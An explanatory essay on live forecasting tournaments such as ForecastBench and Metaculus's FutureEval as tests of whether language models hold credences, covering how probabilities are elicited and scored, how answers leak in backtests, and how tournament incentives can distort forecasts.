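# Live forecasting tournaments as tests of language model probability judgments

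## Credences, probability forecasts and how they are compared

In a live forecasting tournament, entrants state probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Many entrants are now large language models, which are neural networks that produce text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament that gives models 1,000 questions every two weeks, on topics from core inflation to the number of protests in Niger.

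A model in a tournament answers each question with a probability, such as 70%. A person who gives that number is normally reporting how confident they are. The model may be doing the same, or it may be producing text that only resembles such a report. Tournament records are evidence about which it is doing, because a model cannot have memorised the answers to questions that are still unresolved.

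### What a credence is

Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. Titelbaum's *Precise Credences* groups credences with the attitudes of outright belief, disbelief and suspended judgment. Most theorists hold that the number is part of the attitude rather than its content. Children can be more confident of one thing than another without a concept of probability, and an adult can be 60% confident that the chance of rain is 70%.

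In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's degree of belief in an event, or credence, as the rate at which the person would bet on it. This definition works poorly for people whose betting changes from one day to the next. Betting now counts as one sign of a credence among several, and Titelbaum describes a credence as a mental state linked in many ways to behaviour and other attitudes.

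For example, an investor wonders whether the central bank will cut interest rates next month, with a jobs report due before the decision. She assigns a credence of 0.2 to a weak report followed by a cut, 0.2 to a weak report and no cut, 0.1 to a strong report and a cut, and 0.5 to a strong report and no cut. The four numbers sum to 1. Her credence in a cut is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so her credence in no cut must be 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists Probabilism, the requirement that credences fit together in this way, as one of two core norms for credences. People who violate it are vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

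The other core norm concerns evidence. If the jobs report turns out weak, the investor drops both strong-report possibilities to zero and scales up what remains, keeping the ratio between them. Her credence in a cut rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Her choices should change too. Before the report she had reason to refuse a $40 ticket that pays $100 if the bank cuts; afterwards the same ticket is a bargain. (Someone who hates gambling may refuse it anyway, which is one reason why betting makes a poor definition.)

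### The dispute over attributing confidence to models

When a model generates text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model generates the characters "70%" in the same way as the rest of the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues from this that a model trained on text learns how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right when they express it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) raises the same suspicion of imitation, and reports tests in which GPT-4 and similar models overstated their confidence and no single prompting method fixed this. Those models are now old, but the suspicion does not depend on their failures, because a model that imitates people well would also produce plausible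 numbers.

Researchers who test models freely write that a model is "80% confident" of something. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether the researchers mean this literally, whether it could be true, and whether anyone could tell. They think the researchers do mean it literally. The researchers describe models as confident about films and chemistry, so "confident" cannot be shorthand for how likely one word is to follow another. The researchers also often say they want honest models, which would make little sense if they only wanted a usable number.

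Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that language models have credences. A model that navigates a simulated environment by text commands may have degrees of confidence about the layout, but it may instead be exploiting statistical patterns in language. Separate small networks called probes can read a model's internal activity and predict, better than chance, whether the statement the model is processing is true. The model therefore contains information about truth, but that information need not take the form of a belief, let alone one that comes in degrees.

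Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model's "70%" does not literally state a probability. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) address a more common objection, that a model only predicts the next token and so cannot believe anything. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, and humans still came to track the truth in at least some areas. They leave open whether models have done the same.

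What behavioural experiments can show about a language model's credences depends on what "credence" means. Keeling and Street use the word for a real inner state that helps to cause behaviour. Many economists use it for whatever number makes sense of an agent's choices, and behavioural experiments can show a lot about credences in that sense.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a medical condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If, among patients given a 30% probability, a model chose treatment more often for those who were ill, it had information not reflected in its stated probability. The models did have such information, though the amount was small for the strongest ones.

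Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, which were screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability or a rating, and others for a decision or a bet. They fitted one hidden number per case using some of the answers and checked whether it predicted the held-out answers. For capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the best models, a single stated probability provided more than 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models did worse, and they often required a higher probability before acting when the same choice was presented as a bet.

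The experiment is decent evidence that a strong model's stated probability is related to some of its other behaviour. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the hidden number is a belief. The experiment also does not test whether the numbers are good forecasts.

### Three ways to get a probability from a model

Keeling and Street sort the methods of measuring a model's confidence into three groups and illustrate them with the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is in the claim and record its stated probability. A researcher can also ask "true or false?" and look up the probability that the network assigns to the token "True". Finally, a researcher can ask who directed the film 100 times and count the answers. If 95 of them name Fincher, that would suggest a confidence of about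 95%.

None of these is a clean reading. Counting answers has the problem that the counts depend on settings outside the model. One of them, the temperature *T*, enters the formula that turns the network's raw scores *x* into token probabilities:

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

Suppose that at temperature *T* = 1 a model gives "yes" 75% and "no" 25%, odds of three to one. At *T* = 0.5 the odds become nine to one, so "yes" comes up in 90% of complete sampled answers. At *T* = 2 it comes up in about 63%, although the network is the same. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, as the natural setting, but they see no established reason why the resulting frequencies should equal credences. A simpler worry is that a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 who always names the likelier outcome will say "yes" every time, so the frequency of "yes" will not match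 the credence.

Token probabilities are assigned to words, whereas credences are assigned to claims. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same claim, so one would have to add their probabilities to get a credence. It is unclear how to count the probability of "probably". Rewording the question without changing its meaning can also change the probabilities.

Keeling and Street object to stated probabilities because sampling makes the reported number partly a matter of chance. This means a single report cannot simply be the credence, but it can still be informative, just as a jittery thermometer can. The results of Smolin and Wilder suggest that in strong models the report is quite informative.

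A model's stated confidence can differ widely from the confidence implied by its token probabilities, so a finding about one does not automatically hold for the other. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested how confident models were in their own answers and found that stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on the same questions. The size of that gap may not carry over to the models that lead tournaments, because one of the models tested was Gemma-3-4B, a small model that answered about 16% of the questions correctly.

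Tournaments use stated probabilities. Organisers can collect these without access to a model's internals and use them to score people and models in the same way.

### Scoring the forecasts

We can only tell whether 60% was a better forecast than 90% by looking at a group of events, because a single event either happens or does not. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains that about 60 of 100 events with a forecast of 0.6 should occur, and about 90 of 100 with a forecast of 0.9. Forecasts that pass this check are calibrated. Calibration is useful because, as Höltgen proves, a decision-maker can add up forecasts that are calibrated across events with the same stakes and work out the total payoff in advance, without knowing which events will occur.

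An entrant can be well calibrated without knowing anything about individual questions. If 40% of a tournament's questions resolve "yes", an entrant who forecasts 40% every time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, which is the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not. It is also possible to have perfect discrimination and poor calibration, for example by giving 55% to everything that happens and 45% to everything that does not.

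The Brier score, the most common score in this field, depends on both calibration and discrimination, and statisticians can split it into parts that measure each. It is the average over questions of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and an entrant who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they actually believe, and as strictly proper if no other forecast scores as well in expectation. The table shows expected scores for a forecaster whose credence is 0.7. The last column uses the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper scoring rule.

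| Stated probability | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not | Expected Brier score | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the Brier score the honest 70% does best, while the plain distance rewards the forecaster for claiming certainty.

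The logarithmic score is strictly proper too. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 99% to an event that does not happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The logarithmic score for the same forecast is 4.6, rising to 6.9 at 99.9%, and it has no maximum. According to LessWrong's entry *Scoring Rules*, all the scores on the forecasting platform Metaculus are versions of the logarithmic score. One of these is the Peer score, described in *Metaculus Introduces New Forecast Scores, New Leaderboard*, which rates forecasters against others on the same question.

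A proper score gives a forecaster a reason to report honestly only if the forecaster wants a good score. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model cannot receive payment and might not care about money if it could. So even though honest reporting is the best policy under a proper score, using one does not show that a model reports honestly.

### Markets and superforecasters

A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. One standard is the prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 62 cents serves as a forecast of roughly 62%. Other platforms collect forecasts directly and combine them. Both methods produce crowd forecasts, and ForecastBench takes many of its questions from sites that publish them, including Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. The usual standard for individual skill is the superforecaster, a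 person selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments.

### Why accuracy is not enough

A model's score does not settle whether it has credences. Yamin and colleagues note that a decision-maker's real beliefs may be inaccurate or badly calibrated, and an accurate number may be someone else's. A model that finds a market price of 62% and writes 62% will score exactly as well as the market. Anticipating this, the ForecastBench organisers fill in the crowd forecast when an entrant leaves a market question blank, so copying the price scores no better than not answering.

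Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like state inside a model. It should be accurate where one would expect the model to know the answer, coherent even when the wording changes, uniform across subjects, and used when the model produces its output. They doubt that claims about future events can help much in testing accuracy, because nobody yet knows whether they are true. A live tournament partly solves this problem by waiting for the outcomes. It tests use less well, since entrants submit a number and seldom have to act on it.

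Researchers can use tournament forecasts, and experiments on the same kinds of question, to test for five properties that one would expect a model's credences to have. Each property can be present to a greater or lesser degree.

1. The stated probabilities fit the outcomes, in calibration and in discrimination.
2. They are stable: a model that gets the same question again, with the same information, gives about the same number. If the answers range from 30% to 80%, it is hard to say which of them was the model's opinion.
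3. They cohere between questions. A model should not give a recession this year a higher probability than a recession this year or next.
4. They respond suitably to other people's forecasts. A market price is evidence, so a model that sees one should usually move towards it, by an amount that depends on what the price adds to the information it already has.
5. They belong to the model. Many tournament entries are bots, in which a language model sits inside a scaffold, the software that searches for news, averages several runs and sometimes corrects the final figure. A number that owes its good qualities to the averaging or the correction is weak evidence about the credences of the model inside.

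## How live tournaments keep the answers out of reach

Live tournaments collect forecasts before the events happen. Two of the main ones are the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval.

### One round of ForecastBench

One question in the round of September 28, 2025 was whether the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu in the country before the new year. The question came from Metaculus, and Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, give it as an example of a market question, one that people are already forecasting or betting on elsewhere.

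The other half of the round consisted of dataset questions, which a program generates by filling in templates with public data. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before December 27 than in an average 30-day period over the past year. The riot counts come from ACLED, a database of conflicts around the world. Other dataset questions use economic series, share prices or Wikipedia pages.

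Both kinds of question come from a question bank, which the program updates every night. As Karger and colleagues describe it, the program adds new questions, removes resolved ones and uses a language model to filter out poor ones. It takes heavily traded market questions because these tend to be better.

Ten days before forecasts are due, the program draws a round of questions from the bank and records the current crowd forecast for each market question, which the organisers call the freeze value. For the bird flu question, this would have been the Metaculus forecast from about September 18. Dataset questions also come with a number, such as the recent count of riots.

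The organisers allowed the ten days so that they could survey human forecasters on some of the same questions. Models get much less time. In *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds tell teams that the questions appear at midnight UTC on the due date and that forecasts must arrive before the day ends. Karger and colleagues chose the short window to make the system harder to game. An entrant gives one probability for a market question and up to eight for a dataset question, each for a different date between one week and ten years ahead.

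Market questions resolve when their platform declares an answer, and dataset questions resolve when their date arrives and the data come in. Later corrections to the figures in the database can change the answer on ForecastBench.

The scoring starts from the Brier score. Suppose an entrant gave the bird flu question 6% and the answer was no, for a Brier score of 0.0036. That is an excellent score on an easy question. Models released a year apart answer different questions, so the organisers need to adjust for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public code and data, explains how they do this for market questions on the main leaderboard. They take the entrant's Brier score and subtract the Brier score of the market price on the due date. If that price was 2%, its score was 0.0004, and the entrant did worse than the market by 0.0032. An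 entrant who submitted exactly the market price would get zero.

The organisers average these differences, add back the average difficulty of all market questions and convert the result to a scale called the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as follows, where *B* is the Brier score:

Brier Index = (1 − √*B*) × 100%

On the index, perfect foresight scores 100% and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50%. The superforecasters' market forecasts beat the due-date price by 0.0173 on average. Subtracting that from the average difficulty in August 2026, which was 0.0769, gives them an adjusted score of 0.0596 and an index of about 75.6%. The overall score weights market and dataset questions equally.

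### Which ForecastBench rules still hold

Several of the benchmark's rules have changed since Karger and colleagues described it. The table compares their design with the rules given in the organisers' later posts and in Dominus.

| Rule | Original design | Later rules |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per round | 1,000, half of them about pairs of events | 500, half market and half dataset |
| Date of the crowd forecast shown | 10 days before forecasts are due | Unchanged |
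| Time for models to answer | 24 hours | Unchanged |
| Market questions that are still open | Scored against the latest crowd forecast | Left out until they resolve |
| Main score | Brier score | Brier Index, adjusted for difficulty |

The change to open market questions matters for the study of credences because the old rule immediately penalized entrants who disagreed with the crowd, even if events later proved them right. Dominus could reproduce the superforecasters' published market score from resolved questions alone, which indicates that the old rule no longer applies.

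The organisers may also have stopped filling in the crowd forecast for unanswered market questions. Dominus reports that missing forecasts are set to 50% and that an entrant must answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard.

ForecastBench has separate leaderboards for models on their own and for more elaborate systems. The baseline leaderboard tests models as their developers released them, with a standard prompt, no tools and no crowd forecast. On the tournament leaderboard, teams may add search, further training or several models working together, and they receive the crowd forecast with each market question. New entries appear on the tournament leaderboard after 50 days. Before then, they can appear on a preliminary leaderboard, which ranks them on dataset questions alone after about ten days, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached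 parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

A result on the baseline leaderboard is easier to attribute to the model, since the model runs without a scaffold. But the model has no information about recent events beyond its training data and the short text of the question, so its forecast of 20% may be sensible for someone who has not read the news for months. The organisers told Dominus that they plan to retire this leaderboard. In July 2026 they also announced new dataset questions, a new round of superforecasts and questions about quantiles for that autumn. In a quantile question, a forecaster might give the inflation rate that they think the actual rate has a 90% chance of falling below.

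### FutureEval

The main part of FutureEval is a tournament for bots. Metaculus holds it three times a year, with $50,000 in prizes and 300 to 500 questions each season. Some of the questions come from the main Metaculus site, and staff write others for the tournament.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the season that ran from January to April 2026. A new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. Slightly more than half of the questions had a yes-or-no answer. Most of the others had a numerical answer, such as the average US gasoline price in April, and bots had to give a probability distribution over the possible values. A distribution shows more of a forecaster's uncertainty than a single percentage. For example, two bots may agree that the price is 50% likely to be above $4 but disagree widely about the chance that it reaches $6.

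Ten of Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, whom it chooses for their records on the site, answered 99 of the bots' scored questions, which staff picked at random from each week's list. The Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots could not see those forecasts or comments, and they answered during the last 90 minutes of the three days. Metaculus compared the forecasts that stood when each question closed, so neither side had later news than the other.

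Metaculus compared the groups by combining the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and doing the same for the ten best bots. It chose those bots by their scores on questions the Pros had not answered. Choosing them by their scores on the shared questions would have favored bots that had been lucky on those questions, and the same luck would then have raised the bot team's score in the comparison. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the next season's match-up, again between ten Pros and ten bots, was a near tie.

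Metaculus also runs MiniBench, a two-week tournament with about 60 questions and a $1,000 prize pool. Software writes and resolves the questions. The tournament gives bot makers quick feedback, although Metaculus expects the results to be noisier.

Bots in these tournaments differ in many ways besides the underlying model, so Metaculus also keeps a leaderboard on which every model gets the same prompt. The prompt contains the question, some background, the resolution criteria, the date and a summary of recent news, but no crowd forecast. Metaculus asks the model to describe one scenario leading to each answer before giving its final probability, and tells it that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

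This setup falls between the two main ForecastBench leaderboards because the models get news but little other help. Metaculus's bots generally run the prompt five times and submit a combination of the results, so a score usually reflects several answers rather than one. The advice about the status quo may also lower the probabilities models give on questions about change, in which case some of their apparent caution comes from the prompt.

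The leaderboard only counts forecasts from the year after a model's first forecast, because models tend to do worse as their training data age.

### Prophet Arena and FutureX

Prophet Arena takes its questions from prediction markets and limits models to a fixed set of news sources. In *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) object that this removes the search for information, which may be the most important part of forecasting. But the restriction helps in studying credences, because when two models have read the same articles and give 30% and 60%, the difference must come from how they interpreted the articles or what they already knew. FutureX, a live benchmark from 2025, instead tests agents, including some that search the web and use other tools. It adds questions daily, and software collects both the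 questions and the answers.

### Why backtests leak

Waiting for events takes months, so researchers often use backtests. They pick a past date, try to hide from the model everything that happened afterwards, and ask it to forecast events whose outcomes the researchers already know. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that information about the outcomes can still reach the model in several ways.

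Answers can reach a model through its training data. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for each model to warn users that it may be out of date, but the cutoff does not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Some cutoffs describe only the first stage of training, and later stages can add newer material. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked it for the date Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it answered that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it before asking that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. They concede that this could have been a good guess, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. Still, a model's denial that it has information about an event is poor evidence that the event is missing from its training data.

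Limiting a search by date doesn't reliably exclude later information. Google and other search engines let users exclude pages published after a certain date, but publishers often update a page without changing its date. An old article may also appear beside current news in a sidebar, advertisement or comment section. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize.

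Search results can reveal information about later events even when the pages themselves haven't changed, because today's search engine ranks old pages using what people have since found important. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before the pandemic put the city's Institute of Virology near the top. A forecaster in 2018 would have had no reason to read about the institute, but a model in a backtest gets a hint that it matters.

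The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone had asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If the question appears in a 2025 backtest, a model can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been known yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a well-known dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% of those in another dataset.

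Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event also tend to give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless someone had found one. On yes-or-no questions from the same dataset, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

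Researchers can reduce these leaks by testing only on events after the model's release, using questions that would be settled by now whatever the outcome, and searching a stored collection of old articles. Filtering out pages that mention later events is less reliable because some leaks get past the filter. The filter can also make the task too easy. If an article pointed to the wrong outcome and its publisher later updated it, the filter removes the whole article, including the earlier text that would have misled a real forecaster.

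When Alur and colleagues tested Bridgewater's system, they built software to detect leaked information in its search results and concluded that their findings stood. Such an audit works best on pages that openly mention a later event, and is less likely to catch a bias in the search engine's selection of old pages. Their second check was more convincing because it used prediction markets that were still open, where no such leak was possible. Those results agreed with the backtests, though the sample was modest.

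In the spring of 2026, Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) noted that every outside claim of bots matching the best humans relied on backtests, and that no live test had reproduced the result. That July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity based on live forecasts by the models, but it compared them with human forecasts from 2024.

### What live questions do not rule out

A model that cannot know the answer to a live question may still find somebody else's forecast. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger point out that the crowd forecasts in ForecastBench are ten days old when entrants answer, so an entrant who wants to copy the market would do better to look up the current price. Dominus measured the advantage on 3,175 resolved questions, where the old price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the price on the due date had a score of 0.0767. Tournament entrants may use any tools they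 like, and a model with web access could find the price even if nobody told it to look. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, but a bot could still find a betting market on the same event.

Some answers are also close to settled when the forecasts are due. The September 2025 round of ForecastBench included a market question on whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties between June 2 and September 30. Entrants answered on September 28, with two days left. By Dominus's count, half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. A model can do well on these by reading the news and noticing that little can still change. That skill is useful, but these questions are a weaker test of how the model weighs conflicting evidence.

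Dataset questions can have the same weakness. The riot question covered the 30 days before its resolution date, which was three months away. If that date had been one week away, 23 of the 30 days would already have passed, and a model with access to up-to-date counts would have most of the answer.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raises another concern, that developers now know the dataset questions' templates and data sources and can prepare for them. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters and has an interest in the comparison, but the point is sound. A team could fit a statistical formula to years of riot counts and have its bot report the result. A 35% from that bot would be an honest forecast of an unknown event, but it would reveal almost nothing about the language model's credences.

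Ambiguous wording can make forecasts hard to compare even when nobody knows the outcome. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement for a stock market listing before March 15. Companies can submit a confidential draft before they file publicly, so a forecaster has to know which filing counts. Two forecasters who agree about what OpenAI will do may give 20% and 50% because they read the question differently. Careful resolution criteria prevent most such cases, but problems remain. Metaculus annulled 30 of the season's 327 questions, and it dropped one of the Pros' 100 questions because its wording did not allow a clear resolution.

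## What a tournament score can and cannot show about a probability

### Splitting the Brier score

A forecaster who knows a lot but states it too cautiously can get the same Brier score as one who knows less but states it accurately. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that distinguishes these cases. It groups the questions by the probability the forecaster gave. Group k contains the n_k questions given probability f_k, and ō_k is the share of those events that happened. The share across all N questions is ō.

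Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − ō_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (ō_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term is miscalibration, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The second is discrimination, which lowers the score and grows as the groups' event frequencies differ more from the overall average. The third is the uncertainty in the questions, which no forecaster can change. It is 0.25 when half of the events happen and 0.09 when one in ten does.

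Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara forecast the same 100 events, and 50 of them happen. Ana always says 50%. Ben says 80% for 50 of the events, and 40 of those happen. He says 20% for the other 50, and 10 of those happen. Cara has Ben's information and sorts the events into the same two groups, but she says 60% where he says 80% and 40% where he says 20%.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
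|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Cara | 60% or 40% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Anyone who has seen Cara's record can easily correct her forecasts by replacing 60% with 80% and 40% with 20%, which multiplies her log-odds by about 3.4 and makes her score equal to Ben's. No such rule can help Ana, because it would give the same new number to all 100 of her questions, and 50% is already the best single number for them. To improve her score, she needs information about the individual questions.

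Cara's score does not show what she believes. She may have a credence of 80% and say 60% out of caution, or she may underrate her evidence and have a credence of 60%. Her score would be the same either way. The total score shows even less, because a calibrated forecaster with weaker information, who says 72% or 28%, would also score about 0.20.

In Metaculus's bot tournament for the last quarter of 2024, the Pros scored better than the best bot, although both looked well calibrated. Metaculus attributed the difference to discrimination. The Pros' average probability was 44 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that did not, compared with 26 points for the bot. If the bot was calibrated, a correction like Cara's could not have closed that gap. But the evidence for calibration was weak, because Metaculus sorted each side's forecasts into five groups of just over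 20 questions. In a group that size, events with a true chance of 76% could easily happen 67% or 85% of the time.

Good calibration can also be less useful than good discrimination, the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions asking whether each of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom is elected, and 0.5% to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, since one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but she knew more. Her Brier score is 0.0085, better than the first forecaster's 0.0099, because in Murphy's formula she loses 0.0005 through miscalibration and gains 0.0019 through discrimination. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues plot the two components against each other in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*.

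The mix of questions affects how much each forecasting skill counts toward the score. Paleka and colleagues compare two forecasters on a set of 50 questions with even odds and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. The first predicts the outcome of every rare-event question perfectly but says 50% on the rest, for an average Brier score of 0.125. The second always says 5% on the rare events but cuts the score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, and wins with an average of about 0.10, since lower is better. A low average Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a model's small probabilities are accurate, and those probabilities may matter most if the rare events are disasters.

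### Comparing entrants who answered different questions

For market questions on its tournament leaderboard, ForecastBench measures each entrant against the market price and then adds a constant, C, the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions.

Dataset questions have no market price. Bastani and colleagues explain that the organisers estimate the difficulty of these questions with a two-way fixed effects model, in which each Brier score is the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and an error.

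The method compares entrants who answered no questions in common by using other entrants who answered questions from both sets. Suppose the superforecasters score 0.10 on an early round and an old model scores 0.14. On a later round, the old model scores 0.20 and a new model scores 0.17. Because the old model did 0.06 worse on the later round, the method treats that round as 0.06 harder and estimates that the new model would have scored 0.11 on the early one, just behind the superforecasters.

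The estimate depends on the assumption that the old model was equally skilled in both rounds. A model without access to news gets worse as its training data age, which would make the later round look harder than it was and the new model look better than it is. According to Dominus, the organisers reduce this problem by excluding models more than a year past their training cutoff from the difficulty estimates.

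The market adjustment assumes instead that an entrant's lead or deficit against the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that the gap varies with difficulty. When the market's Brier score rose by 0.10 from one question to another, the average entrant's rose by only about 0.067. An entrant with more than its share of hard questions will therefore look somewhat better than it should. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their adjusted score by less than 0.001, so they did not benefit from this. The organisers also tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill they knew. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for a ranking by plain Brier scores.

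The last step converts the adjusted score to the Brier Index, which can change even when the forecasts do not. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and Dominus calculates that their lead of 0.0173 over the market has not changed since. In April 2026, C was about 0.056, so their adjusted score was 0.039 and their index was 80.3%. By August, harder questions had entered the pool and C had risen to 0.077, which lowered the index for the same forecasts to 75.6%. Comparing a model's August index with the superforecasters' April index would therefore place the model almost five points too low relative to them.

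The timing of resolutions can also distort scores. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions on whether something will happen within ten years, each with a 20% chance. After one year, about two of the events have happened, and no question can have resolved "no" yet. On those two questions, an entrant who says 50% scores 0.25, and one who correctly says 20% scores a worse 0.64. The entrant who says 50% stays ahead until the tenth year, when the "no" resolutions arrive. In its 2024 analysis, Metaculus avoided this by ignoring early resolutions until a question's scheduled date. ForecastBench counts a market question once it resolves, so its market scores may contain some of this bias.

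Metaculus avoids estimating difficulty by comparing entrants on the same question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score as the average difference between one entrant's logarithmic score and everybody else's, multiplied by 100. If p_i is the probability that entrant i gave to what actually happened, and there are n entrants, then

Peer score = 100 × [ln p_i − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} ln p_j]

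Peer scores on each question sum to zero, so an entrant's score depends on the other entrants' forecasts. An entrant who gave 70% to an event that happened gets +34 if everyone else gave 50%, and −13 if everyone else gave 80%. A bot's peer score can therefore rise from one season to the next because its rivals got worse.

For the match between bots and Pros, Metaculus uses a peer score with just two entrants, the head-to-head score:

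Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(p_bot / p_Pro)

One question from late 2024 was whether Nvidia would have the largest market value in the world at the end of the year. The Pros gave this a 72% chance and the best bot gave it 3%, apparently because the bot put the company's value at $1.2 trillion when it was $3.6 trillion. Nvidia did not finish first. The bot had given 97% to the actual outcome and the Pros 28%, so the bot gained 124 points from a factual error.

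### When the honest forecast is a poor way to win

A proper scoring rule rewards honest reports from a forecaster who wants the best expected score, but an entrant may want to finish first instead. Sempere and Lawsen point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that prizes for the top few places give people a reason to distort their probabilities.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with a contest to forecast 100 coin flips. Before it starts, the organiser secretly tosses a fair coin. If that coin lands heads, each flip in the contest has a 2/3 chance of heads, and if it lands tails, each has a 1/3 chance. Entrants submit all their forecasts before seeing any flips. As far as they know, every flip has an even chance of heads, so the honest forecast is 1/2. The table shows the expected logarithmic score per flip, where lower is better.

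| Forecast for every flip | Hidden coin heads | Hidden coin tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The honest entrant has the best average score but wins only about 4% of contests, because beating both of the others requires between 42 and 58 heads. In the other contests, the winner is whichever of the other two entrants guessed the hidden coin correctly.

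The outcome of a single election or war can affect many questions in a tournament. In September 2024, the answers to many questions about 2025, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments, depended partly on who would win the US presidential election. An honest forecaster would have averaged over both possible winners. An entrant set on first place could instead have picked one candidate and answered every question as if that candidate had already won. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who used similar reasoning, trying to maximise the chance of winning and preferring forecasts that few competitors shared.

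Committing to one scenario can affect a leaderboard even if nobody plans it. If many bots favor different outcomes, the top bot will often be an overconfident one whose guess came true. Paleka and colleagues thought it unclear whether models deliberately commit to one scenario, since the models of 2025 were not very consistent across questions.

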